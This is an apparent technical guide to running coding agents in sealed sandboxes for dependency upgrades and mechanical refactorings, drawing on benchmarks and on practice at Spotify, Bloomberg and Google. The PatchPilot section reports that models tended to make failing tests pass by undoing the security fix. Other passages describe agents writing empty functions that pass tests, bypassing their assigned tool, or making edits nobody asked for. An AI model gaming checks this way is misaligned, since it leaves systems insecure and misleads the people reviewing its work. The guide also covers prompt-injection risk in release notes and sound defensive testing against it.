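| Results in no particular order since version 9 | Files in the archive may change places | Sort the list, or decide that order doesn't matter |
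| Promises instead of callbacks since version 9 | None, because js-wacz uses the synchronous function | None |
| Node 16 or later since version 9 | None, because js-wacz requires Node 18 | None |

The instructions can then be short. They should tell the agent that the lockfile already selects glob 10.3.3, that it may edit source and test files but not the package list or lockfile, and that it should finish by running `npm test` and `npm run lint`. They should also explain that the run has no network access and how to report a missing package.

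### The agent's part

The agent installs the packages from the cache and runs the tests. Node stops with an error that the module has no default export. The agent searches for `glob` and finds it in the program and its test file, and the stored manual gives the replacement. The usage text for 10.3.3, which Socket reproduces, includes an example of `globSync` and explains that it returns a list of paths directly.

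An easy mistake is to call `glob`, which glob 10 also exports, and loop over the result. `glob` returns a promise, an object that delivers the list later, so the program crashes and the tests catch the error. The agent could also import `glob` by name and keep the old `glob.sync` call, which the new version still accepts. This repair differs from the human one but works just as well, so the operator should judge the result by running it instead of comparing it with an expected patch.

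The finished change touches two files and fewer than ten lines. A size limit of 50 lines would be generous.

### Checking the result

Luo and colleagues validated each of their tasks by testing four states of the project. They split the original pull request into three parts: the version change m, the code repair c and the updated tests t. With b for the project before the upgrade, the glob example should give these results:

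| State | glob version | Program | Tests | Required result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| b | 8.1.0 | Old | Old | Pass |
| b + m + t | 10.3.3 | Old | Updated | Fail |
| b + m + c + t | 10.3.3 | Repaired | Updated | Pass |
| b + c + t | 8.1.0 | Repaired | Updated | Fail |

The second state confirms that the upgrade breaks something, and the third confirms that the repair fixes it. The last state rules out tasks that an agent could pass without upgrading. An operator can use the first three as release checks but doesn't need the last, because the lockfile already forces the upgrade. Code that works with both versions can even help if the team later has to roll back the upgrade.

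The usual rule of restoring the original tests doesn't work for this upgrade, because the original test file imports glob the old way and fails however good the repair is. The operator can update the import and call in the test file before the run and keep that file outside the bundle. Alternatively, a reviewer can confirm that the agent changed only those lines and left every assertion alone.

The updated tests can still miss errors in two ways. In a later copy of Harvard Library Innovation Lab's *index.test.js*, one test compares the number of recordings in a finished archive with the number of files that `globSync` finds in the test folder. If the new version of glob missed a file, both counts would be too low by the same amount and the test would still pass. Replacing the `globSync` call with a fixed number would solve this.

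No test checks the order of the files either. Harvard Library Innovation Lab's *index.js* writes them into the archive in whatever order glob returns them, and the human repair did not add sorting. The harm is probably small, because each archive has an index that gives the location of every page. But anyone comparing the file lists of two archives may see differences unrelated to their contents.

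### When the new version needs another package

glob 10 depends on packages that glob 8 didn't use, including one called `path-scurry`. Suppose the operator's script had downloaded only glob itself. The offline installation would then stop and name the missing package before the agent had started.

A package that the lockfile doesn't mention is harder to catch. For example, ecosyste.ms' *chore(deps): bump glob from 11.1.0 to 13.0.0* (2025), a record of a Dependabot pull request, shows that a later release, glob 13, no longer includes the `glob` terminal command. Anyone who wants the command has to install a separate package, `glob-bin`.

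js-wacz doesn't use this command, but imagine a project whose build script does. The operator prepares an upgrade to glob 13, and every package in the lockfile installs correctly. Then the agent runs the build and gets the error "glob: not found". A workaround with `find` could go wrong unnoticed, because `find` interprets patterns differently.

Under the procedure described earlier, the agent writes a request and stops:

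```
missing      glob-bin, a version that works with glob 13.0.0
needed for   the "build" script in package.json
error        glob: not found
evidence     docs/glob-changelog.md, entry for version 13
```

The evidence line matters because an agent without the changelog would have to guess the package's name, and a stranger may have registered the name it guesses. The operator checks that glob's maintainers publish `glob-bin`, applies the usual waiting period, adds the package to the lockfile and starts a new run with a new bundle.

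Java projects have the same problem when they upgrade the test library JUnit from version 4 to 5. Projects that also use Mockito, a library for imitating parts of a program in tests, normally need an extra Mockito package to work with JUnit 5. A team that does many upgrades can keep a list of such extra packages and include them in the bundle from the start.

### Harder upgrades

Most upgrades that need repairs are harder than this one. Luo and colleagues collected 4,660 pull requests in which people had added code to an update bot's changes. The four-state test and other filters reduced these to DepBench, a set of 203 tasks in JavaScript, Java, Go, Rust and Python. An unrelated benchmark discussed below has the same name.

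Each agent started from the old version and had an hour to complete the upgrade. The best combination of model and harness, GPT-5.5 in GitHub's Copilot CLI, completed 100 of the 203 tasks (49.3%). The same model completed 99 in Codex, 81 in OpenCode and 70 in Claude Code, so the harness made a large difference. Every combination failed the same 65 tasks.

Luo and colleagues blocked the pages of the project that the agent was repairing but let agents download packages and read documentation, so the runs were not sealed. Across all ten combinations, agents consulted documentation, release notes or migration guides in only 614 of 2,030 runs (30%). They inspected the installed package or its interface in 1,463 (72%). The winning combination consulted documentation in only 18 of its 203 runs, while Codex did so in 97 and scored one task lower.

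That is encouraging for sealed runs, since the installed package is always in the bundle. But it doesn't show that documentation is useless, because agents may have looked things up mainly on difficult tasks.

Luo and colleagues had two models label the causes of failure in all 1,262 unsuccessful runs, with a third settling disagreements. A run could have several labels. The two models agreed only moderately, so the shares are rough. The most common cause was an incomplete migration (36.5%), in which the agent updated some of the affected code and missed the rest. Code that ran but behaved wrongly (31.5%) and repairs based on a wrong diagnosis (28.6%) were the next most common. Installation or build problems appeared in 17% of the failures. Good preparation could prevent some of these failures by exposing the problems before the agent starts.

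Some of the failures are debatable. In one task, a library for the code-hosting service GitLab changed its ID numbers from `int` to the larger type `int64`. Two agents updated part of the project but converted the numbers back to `int` in a helper function. Both failed because the hidden tests expected `int64` throughout, as the project's developers had chosen, even though the library's migration guide permits either solution.

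In another task, a new version of the database library TinkerPop reports an error when a whole number grows too large, where the old version did not. Two agents added code to preserve the old behaviour, and this code failed the updated tests. Restoring the original tests, which expected the old result, would have favoured this repair. For release checks, the operator therefore has to read the release notes for changes in behaviour and decide which old tests should no longer pass.

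Luo and colleagues also wrote DepUpgrader, a short set of instructions for agents. An agent following it confirms the new version, records each old name with its replacement and the evidence for it, searches the whole project for affected code, and makes the smallest consistent edits. It then runs the tests and searches again for leftovers. With these instructions, Copilot CLI completed 115 tasks instead of 100, and Codex 105 instead of 99. Results from an unchanged set-up can vary by several percentage points between runs, so Codex's three-point gain may be chance, but Copilot CLI's seven-point gain is more promising. The instructions are easy to add to a bundle, and they work offline if the bundle includes the right documents.

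### Raw and distilled release notes

The other DepBench comes from *DepRepair* (Yang, Lu and colleagues, 2026). It contains 95 upgrades of ten popular libraries to a new major version, such as JUnit 4 to 5 or the web framework Vue 2 to 3. In 57 of them, the developers' repair used a name from the new version that appeared nowhere in the project's code. An agent that sees only the project has to know such a name from training, unless the operator supplies material that contains it.

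Yang and colleagues tested whether release notes help. Their own method, DepRepair, doesn't use an agent. It prepares a summary and then asks a model for the complete patch in a single call, in these steps:

1. A filter gathers release notes, migration guides and differences between the two versions. A model reduces them to rules, each with an old name, its replacement and the edit required. One JUnit rule replaces `@Before` with `@BeforeEach`.
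2. A locator searches the project for every place where a rule applies, including indirect uses, and lists the file and line.
3. A guide classifies the upgrade and adds advice. For a simple renaming, it tells the model to replace every occurrence. For a change in the library's whole design, it tells the model to restructure the code.

The table gives the share of the 95 upgrades that passed the project's own tests.

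| Method | No release notes | Raw release notes | Distilled notes |
|---|---|---|---|
| One call to GPT-5.5 | 82.1% | 74.7% | 89.5% |
| Codex with GPT-5.5 | 87.4% | 73.7% | Not reported |
| One call to Claude Opus 4.6 | 71.6% | 61.1% | 82.1% |
| Claude Code with Claude Opus 4.6 | 81.1% | 57.9% | Not reported |

Raw notes made every method worse, and Claude Code lost 22 of its 77 successes. DepRepair had the highest score with each model, but it beat the agents without notes by only one or two tasks, which is not statistically significant.

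Yang and colleagues think the raw text led models to conclude that the code needed no changes and return an empty patch. But they report 83 passes and 21 empty patches for Codex without release notes, which adds up to 104 results for 95 tasks. Either some tasks passed with an empty patch, which the benchmark's construction should have prevented, or the rows are mislabeled. The explanation may still be right, but these counts are poor evidence for it.

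Two things limit what an operator can conclude. First, none of the methods could build the project or run its tests while writing the patch. An agent in a sealed run can do both, and an error on the first test run makes it hard to believe that nothing needs changing, so raw notes would probably do less harm. Second, Yang and colleagues don't report results for an agent with distilled notes, the combination a sealed run would use.

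Distilled notes can also lower scores. When Yang and colleagues kept the rules and locations but removed the advice on how to edit, Claude Opus 4.6's score fell to 61.1%, below its score with no help. GPT-5.5 scored 86.3% with the same notes, above its score with no help.

A reasonable policy is to put a one-page summary in the prompt and keep the full release notes in a folder that the agent can search. The summary should also cover changes in behaviour, which a list of old and new names can leave out. For glob, such a list would include `globSync` but might omit that the results are no longer sorted, which is the one change the tests can't detect.

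If a model writes the summary, it reads text from outside the company, and a prompt injection in that text could end up in the summary. The model should run without tools or network access, and a person should read its output. A script can also check that each replacement name exists in the new package. The summary probably matters more for private or very new libraries than it did in this benchmark, where the models' training data may well have included the libraries.

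### Two scores that don't compare

The 89.5% and 49.3% scores come from different benchmarks, so they don't show that DepRepair is nearly twice as good as an agent. Codex with GPT-5.5 scored 87.4% on the benchmark from Yang and colleagues, where it couldn't run any tests, and 48.8% on the one from Luo and colleagues, where it could. Most of the gap must therefore come from the tasks and how the two groups graded them.

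Yang and colleagues chose well-documented upgrades of ten well-known libraries and kept only those with usable release notes. Luo and colleagues took whatever updates the bots had proposed and gave the agents no release notes. They graded the results with hidden tests that often expected new behaviour. Luo's agents also had to change the version and lockfile, which an operator does beforehand in a sealed run.

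Both sets of scores are also getting old. Luo and colleagues used GPT-6 Astra to settle disagreements about failures but did not test it on the upgrades. Current models may do considerably better, so a team should measure its own success rate on a few past upgrades before relying on either set.

### Passing every test and failing in production

js-wacz itself shows how a faulty upgrade could pass. When an archive's index has 3,000 entries or more, the program compresses it with a package called pako. The recordings in the test folder are too small to reach that limit, as a comment in the test file acknowledges. An update that changed how pako compresses data could therefore pass the tests in that file and still produce damaged indexes for large archives. The operator could add a larger recording to the bundle, but only after noticing the gap.

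In *AI Changed How Spotify Builds*, a September 2026 post, Singer, who heads technology and platforms at Spotify, reports that an automated dependency upgrade passed the company's checks that year, then failed in production and affected users. Singer doesn't name the package or explain what went wrong. It is also unclear from the post whether an AI agent was involved, so the incident is evidence more about weak checks than about agents.

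Spotify runs nearly 3,000 production services and has long merged most automated updates without human approval once they pass the checks. According to InfoQ's *Spotify More Than Doubled Monthly Code Changes as AI Accelerated Development* (2026), the number of changes merged each month has more than doubled, so even a low failure rate now produces more incidents.

In response, Spotify is strengthening its checks, expanding its ability to undo changes, and scheduling automated updates for the working hours of the team that owns the service. An operator of sealed runs needs the same measures, because sealing a run doesn't change how the new package behaves with real users and data. The working-hours rule is easy to copy and means someone who knows the service is available if an upgrade fails.

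### PatchPilot

PatchPilot, a working system, already separates ordinary code from the agent in much the same way. AI Engineer's *Giving a Patching Agent Production Access Without Giving It the Keys* (2026) summarises a talk about it by Moritz Johner, whose team built it for a company in finance with thousands of repositories. PatchPilot repairs known security flaws in the container images the company ships.

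A conventional program, which the team calls the controller, handles all the predictable steps. It scans the images, works out which repository produced each one, copies that repository and writes a list of the flaws. Then it starts an agent, which edits files and tests its own work. The agent should install the version that fixes the flaw and avoid unrelated upgrades.

When the agent finishes, the controller checks for leftovers, such as empty files or compiled programs. It then commits the change, opens a pull request and waits for the company's automated tests. If they fail, it starts another agent and gives it the logs. Johner found that models tend to make the tests pass by undoing the security fix, so the instructions forbid this. If the tests still fail after a set number of attempts, the controller hands the problem to a person. The final change always needs a person's approval.

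Only the controller holds the credentials to push code and start the automated tests. A prompt injection in a package's migration guide might mislead the agent, but the agent can't push anything itself. The team tests for this with repositories built to contain hostile instructions.

The runs are not hermetic, because the agent keeps its network access. The team also once gave the agent the host's Docker socket, which exposes the host. It has since stopped doing this and is developing a replacement in which the agent runs inside a microVM with its own copy of Docker. Johner says the new design is still in its infancy.

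Sealing PatchPilot would move more work into the controller. The flaw to fix is already identified, so the controller could often download the corrected version in advance. Finding the other updates needed alongside it would be harder. In Johner's example, a new version of the Go language may require a new version of the Go style checker, which may then reject code that the old version accepted. After each failed test, a person or program would check the log for secrets and hostile text, and a new sealed run would start with the log as an extra input.

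A dependency update can also change more lines than any reviewer will read. One pull request in the talk had about 70,000 changed lines after only a few version bumps. If most of those lines are copies of the packages' own code, the release program can download the approved versions again, compare the files and show the reviewer only the changes that don't match.

The talk doesn't include success rates or costs, so PatchPilot is evidence that a company can run such a system in production, but not of how well it works.

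## Worked example: a mechanical refactoring

A refactoring changes the structure of code but not its behaviour. It is mechanical if a stated rule, such as "replace every call to this function with a call to that one", determines each edit. A mechanical refactoring usually meets all four conditions for a sealed run. Nearly all its inputs are already in the repository, including the old function, its replacement, the calls and the tests.

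Suppose an online shop wants to retire a function in its Java code. The old call, `Prices.formatPrice(amount, currency)`, turns a number into text such as "€9.50". Its replacement, `Prices.displayPrice(currency, amount)`, takes the same values in the opposite order. A text search finds the old name in 400 files, not counting the one that defines it. The shop's figures are illustrative.

### What the repository may not contain

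Some of the 400 files may come from a code generator. If an agent edits them directly, the next build overwrites its work, so someone has to change the generator's template and run the generator again. The generator may be a separate tool that the operator has to add to the bundle. *SWE-Bench ProMax* (Shi, Xu and colleagues, 2026) includes a refactoring of NASA's F Prime flight software that touched 244 files, one of them a template for generated C++ code. In the shop, one template and the 11 files it produces account for 12 of the 400 files.

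Other repositories may also call the function, and the operator has to find them before the run. When Spotify replaced two widely used datasets, it found the affected repositories with a company-wide code search and a catalogue of which pipelines used which data, according to its series of engineering posts, *Background Coding Agents*. If other repositories still need the old function, it has to stay until they have stopped using it, but in the shop no other repository needs it.

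A program can also look up a function by name while it runs, a technique called reflection. The name may be in a configuration file, which the compiler doesn't check. If the program assembles the name from pieces, a text search misses it too. Production logs can record some of these uses. Corchero, Williams and colleagues (2026), in *Hybrid LLM–Deterministic Pipelines for Enterprise-Scale Code Migration at Bloomberg*, used logs to find plugins that a scan of the source code had missed. An operator can add such a log to the bundle, though it covers only code that ran during the recording. In the shop, eight of the 400 files are configuration files that contain the old name, and a person edits them.

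That leaves 400 − 12 − 8 = 380 ordinary source files for the agent.

### Thirty-eight sealed runs

One agent could attempt all 380 files, but it would probably stop too early. Shi and colleagues tested six models on 170 real refactorings, which changed an average of 11.5 source files. The best combination, GPT-5.2 in OpenHands, completed 41.2% of them. Agents often edited the central files correctly but missed other calls, configuration files and test data. When Shi and colleagues looked more closely at two of the models, they found that both edited as many files as the developers on changes of up to about five files, but fewer on larger ones.

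Giving each run a short, explicit list of files makes it easier to finish and to check. The shop's edits are simpler than most of those refactorings, so ten files per run is a reasonable start, which makes 38 runs. They share one set of declared inputs, apart from the file list:

```
repository     shop, one commit for all runs
packages       lockfile and stored packages
system image   Java compiler, build tool, ast-grep
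instructions   task.md, the rule and three sample edits
file list      one of part-01.txt to part-38.txt
usage log      functions looked up by name in the past 30 days
harness        version and hash
model          provider's version name and settings
```

The runs use separate sandboxes, so they can work at the same time. The old function stays in place until the end, which lets the project compile no matter which runs have finished. No two runs may edit the same file, so their patches can't conflict.

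After each run, the release program checks that the agent edited only its ten files, compiles the project, runs the tests and searches the ten files for the old name. Four of the 38 runs fail. In the first two, the agent missed a call. In the third, it edited a file outside its list, and in the fourth, a test no longer passes.

The operator repeats the four runs with the error messages as an extra input. Three now pass, but failure 4 recurs. Its test uses a product without a price, for which `formatPrice` returns empty text and `displayPrice` stops with an error. The rule therefore changes behaviour, and calls in the other 37 runs may have the same problem that no test catches. A person changes `displayPrice` to return empty text as well, which fixes every such call, and the last run passes on its third attempt.

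| Step | Files finished | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| 34 runs pass on the first attempt | 340 | 340 |
| 3 runs pass on the second attempt | 30 | 370 |
| 1 run passes on the third attempt | 10 | 380 |
| A person changes the template and regenerates its files | 12 | 392 |
| A person edits the configuration files | 8 | 400 |

The whole change can still fail after every part has passed. The release program combines the patches, deletes the old function and rebuilds the project, so that the compiler reports any remaining ordinary calls. It then searches the entire repository for the old name and runs the full test suite. In the shop, the tests expose failure 5, in which an invoice program joins "format" and "Price" while it runs and looks up the deleted function. The text search could not have found this call, and the invoice program's file becomes file number 401.

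### Writing a rule instead

Direct editing took 43 agent runs (38 + 4 + 1), and someone has to review edits to 380 files. Alternatively, an agent can study a sample of the files and write a transformation rule that ordinary software applies to all of them. This rule is for ast-grep, a tool that searches and rewrites code:

```
id: replace-format-price
language: java
rule:
  pattern: Prices.formatPrice($AMOUNT, $CURRENCY)
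fix: Prices.displayPrice($CURRENCY, $AMOUNT)
```

`$AMOUNT` and `$CURRENCY` stand for whatever code appears in those positions. ast-grep compares the pattern with the program's syntax tree, which represents its grammatical structure, so it can match a call that spans three lines and ignore the same words in a comment.

Suppose the rule replaces every call in 365 of the 380 files. A search for the old name finds the other 15. Eleven of them import the function directly and call it as `formatPrice(...)`, without `Prices`. The agent writes a second rule for these and limits it to files with that import, because another class could have its own `formatPrice`. The remaining four pass the function to other code instead of calling it, and an agent edits them directly. This covers all 380 files (365 + 11 + 4) in three agent runs instead of 43. The result still needs the same checks, since a rule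 would not have prevented failures 4 and 5.

The reviewer can now read two short rules, a sample of their results and four individual edits. The release program can apply the saved rules to the original commit and confirm that they produce exactly the proposed changes, which it can't do by repeating an agent's edits. If colleagues add calls during the review, the operator applies the rules again. Allain, Blot and colleagues (2026) write in *Code Transformation Rule Synthesis using LLMs* that a rule also saves money on large codebases because the model doesn't have to process every occurrence.

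However, a bad rule introduces the same mistake in hundreds of files. *CodeTaste* (Thillen, Mündler and colleagues, 2026) gave agents detailed instructions for 100 real refactorings, which changed an average of 91.5 files each. It removed the commit history and restricted internet access. A solution that broke the tests scored zero. Otherwise, its score was the share of checks it passed for the removal of old code patterns and the presence of new ones.

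GPT-5.2 averaged 69.6%, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 averaged 32.1%. GPT-5.2 made targeted edits, and its solutions passed the tests on 76% of tasks. Sonnet 4.5 ran indiscriminate search-and-replace commands and passed on 43%. A syntax-tree rule is more selective than plain text replacement, but the operator should still try it on a few files first. Newer models have overtaken those in both benchmarks, so current agents probably make fewer of these errors.

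Direct editing is better for a handful of files, or for calls that vary too much to fit a pattern. *How is Google using AI for internal code migrations?* (2025) gives another reason to let models edit code directly: syntax-tree rules are hard to maintain. Maintenance matters less if an agent writes the rule for one migration and the team never needs it again.

### How well agents write rules

*Agentic Generation of AST Transformation Rules for Fixing Breaking Updates* (Reyes, Baudry and Monperrus, June 2026) tested this method on a harder problem. It used 157 dependency updates that had stopped Java projects from compiling. The agent had to write a program that repaired the project by rewriting its syntax tree, using either JavaParser or Spoon.

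Reyes and colleagues assembled the inputs beforehand, much as an operator would for a sealed run. They supplied the broken project, documentation for the rewriting tool and the new library, and an empty program to fill in. They ran each agent in an isolated environment, though the network may still have been on. Afterwards, they applied each rule to the original project without the agent, in case the agent had also made edits by hand.

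In the table, a rule counts as well-formed if it uses the assigned tool properly and compiles. A repair succeeds if the project then builds and passes its tests.

| Model and tool | Well-formed rules | Successful repairs | Share of well-formed rules | Share of all 157 updates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, JavaParser | 84 | 66 | 78.6% | 42.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Spoon | 103 | 58 | 56.3% | 36.9% |
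| GPT-5.4-mini, JavaParser | 141 | 38 | 27.0% | 24.2% |
| DeepSeek-v3.2, JavaParser | 148 | 29 | 19.6% | 18.5% |
| GPT-5.4-mini, Spoon | 113 | 14 | 12.4% | 8.9% |
| DeepSeek-v3.2, Spoon | 126 | 5 | 4.0% | 3.2% |
| Qwen3-30B, JavaParser | 85 | 2 | 2.4% | 1.3% |
| Qwen3-30B, Spoon | 79 | 0 | 0% | 0% |

The best result, 78.6%, excludes the 73 updates for which Gemini wrote no well-formed JavaParser rule. Gemini often bypassed the assigned tool, for example by replacing text or editing files directly. Some of those attempts may have repaired the project, so 42% could understate Gemini's ability to fix the code by any means. DeepSeek wrote the most well-formed rules, but most of them didn't repair anything.

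When a well-formed rule failed, the project usually still didn't compile, because the rule changed the wrong code or missed a call. This happened in 17 of Gemini's 18 failures with JavaParser, and in the other one the rule couldn't run properly. Execution errors like this were much more common with Spoon, where they affected 31% of DeepSeek's rules. In a refactoring, it is more worrying when a rule lets the project compile but breaks its tests, as 25 of GPT-5.4-mini's 141 JavaParser rules did.

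Reyes and colleagues also took 16 of Gemini's successful rules and applied them, unchanged, to other projects that the same updates had broken. The rules repaired 43 of 129 cases (33.3%). In 72 of the 86 failures, the rule matched nothing because the project used the library differently from the project the agent had seen. In the other 14, the rule was too broad and also renamed an annotation that the new library didn't include. An operator can reduce both problems by giving the agent files that use the old function in as many ways as possible. A file that contains the old name but doesn't match the rule should count as a failure.

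Short ast-grep-style rules have similar weaknesses. Allain and colleagues gave models one example of a change and asked for a rule that reproduced it. Of GPT-5.4's ast-grep rules that ran, 62.5% matched the human edit for single-statement bug fixes in Java, and 49.4% for fixes to whole functions. The others were often too specific or covered only part of the change. The models couldn't test and revise their rules, so an agent that can do both should succeed more often, especially with an edit as small as the shop's.

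### Checking that behaviour is unchanged

The compiler is the easiest check to run. In the shop's code, the amount is a number and the currency is text, so the compiler rejects a call with the two in the wrong order. If both were text, it would accept the mistake. The compiler also can't detect the missing-price problem or the function name that the invoice program assembles. In languages that don't check types before a program runs, such as Python, this check catches far fewer mistakes.

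Tests can catch some of the changes in behaviour that the compiler misses. Dristi and Dwyer (2026), in *A Differential Fuzzing-Based Evaluation of Functional Equivalence in LLM-Generated Code Refactorings*, asked six models to simplify or speed up small Python programs. They ran the old and new versions on 1,000 or 2,000 generated inputs and compared the outputs. Depending on the model, 19–35% of the refactorings changed behaviour. Of the 933 that did, 202 (about 22%) had passed the existing tests.

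The models were older, such as GPT-4o, and had far more freedom than a mechanical task allows, so the 19–35% figure is a poor estimate of the shop's risk. The share that passed the tests is more relevant, because a test suite has the same gaps whoever writes the code.

Comparing outputs is especially useful when one function replaces another, because the operator can do it before any agent starts. Running `formatPrice` and `displayPrice` on a few thousand inputs, including a missing amount, would have revealed failure 4 in advance. *DIFUZZI* (2026) describes a public tool that automates such comparisons.

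The method requires someone to specify which inputs are valid, and no number of matching outputs proves that two programs always agree. Dristi and Dwyer excluded 830 of their 4,368 refactorings that didn't compile or timed out. Code that writes to a database or reads the clock is also hard to compare, though a sandbox with a fixed date and a disposable database helps.

Some faults are easier to see in the code itself. *SWE-Refactor* (2026) found agents that had written empty functions, which compiled and passed the tests but failed a check of the code's structure. In *REFINE* (2026), only 57.1% of refactored outputs passed a check that critical `assert` and `fail` calls were still there. A mechanical refactoring should not change the number of these calls, so a script can count them before and after. If an agent has edited files directly, the operator can also apply a rule to the original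 versions and have a person look at any file where the two results differ.

### Company migrations

Google's early migrations with LLMs still required a lot of human work. *Migrating Code At Scale With LLMs At Google* (Ziftci, Kim et al., 2025) describes 39 migrations over twelve months with 93,574 edits, 69% of them generated by a model. The developers estimated that using the model halved the total time. In another Google migration, which moved 5,359 files to a newer version of the JUnit test library, engineers accepted about 87% of the generated code unchanged. *Customizing an LLM for Enterprise Software Engineering* (2026) reports that human review was the main bottleneck.

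Spotify's dataset migration involved about 1,800 data pipelines. The company rolled out 240 automated pull requests and estimates that they saved ten weeks of engineering work. The agent couldn't read outside documentation, so the team had to put everything in the prompt. The first prompt, adapted from a guide for human engineers, left gaps, and the agent often guessed wrongly which new field replaced an old one. Adding tables of all the replacements fixed most of these errors. The team gave up on pipelines in its least standardised framework, and most of the others had few automatic tests, so their owners had to test the changes by hand.

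These runs were close to sealed. An earlier post in the series, Spotify's *Background Coding Agents* (2025), says the agent worked in a container with "virtually no access to surrounding systems". A second model compared each change with the instructions and rejected about a quarter of them, most often because the agent had done something nobody asked for. By June 2026, the agent had gained more access and could run builds on the company's build servers, according to Spotify's *Coding Is No Longer the Constraint*.

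Bloomberg ran two larger campaigns in 2026, one to move C++ projects to the build tool CMake and one to move Python projects to a new packaging system. Both were meant to leave the programs' behaviour unchanged. For C++, a model extracted the settings from each old build file and fixed templates generated the new one, so engineers could correct a template error in one place for all projects. The Python projects varied too much for templates, so an agent edited each one directly.

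| Campaign | Pull requests | Merged | Rejected | No decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C++ build files | 2,039 | 698 (34.2%) | 165 (8.1%) | 1,176 (57.7%) |
| Python packaging | 294 | 31 (10.5%) | 64 (21.8%) | 199 (67.7%) |

The Python agent had no network access and couldn't leave the repository's folder, so its runs were sealed in the main respects. For the C++ campaign, Corchero and colleagues mention a separate container for each migration but no network block.

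The gap in acceptance doesn't prove that templates work better than direct editing. Bloomberg could compile and test each C++ project before proposing a change, while a Python change might fail only after its owners deployed it. The C++ campaign also started earlier and had a part-time engineer to help with reviews.

In both campaigns, most pull requests received no decision. The migrations had no deadline, and the owners still had to review, test and deploy each change. Of 51 repositories whose owners rejected the Python change, 34 later completed the migration themselves, and 14 of those reused most of the agent's work. Developers often started a new pull request because they couldn't add their own fixes to the agent's, so Bloomberg plans to allow that. It also plans to run each Python project's own tests before asking anyone to review the change.
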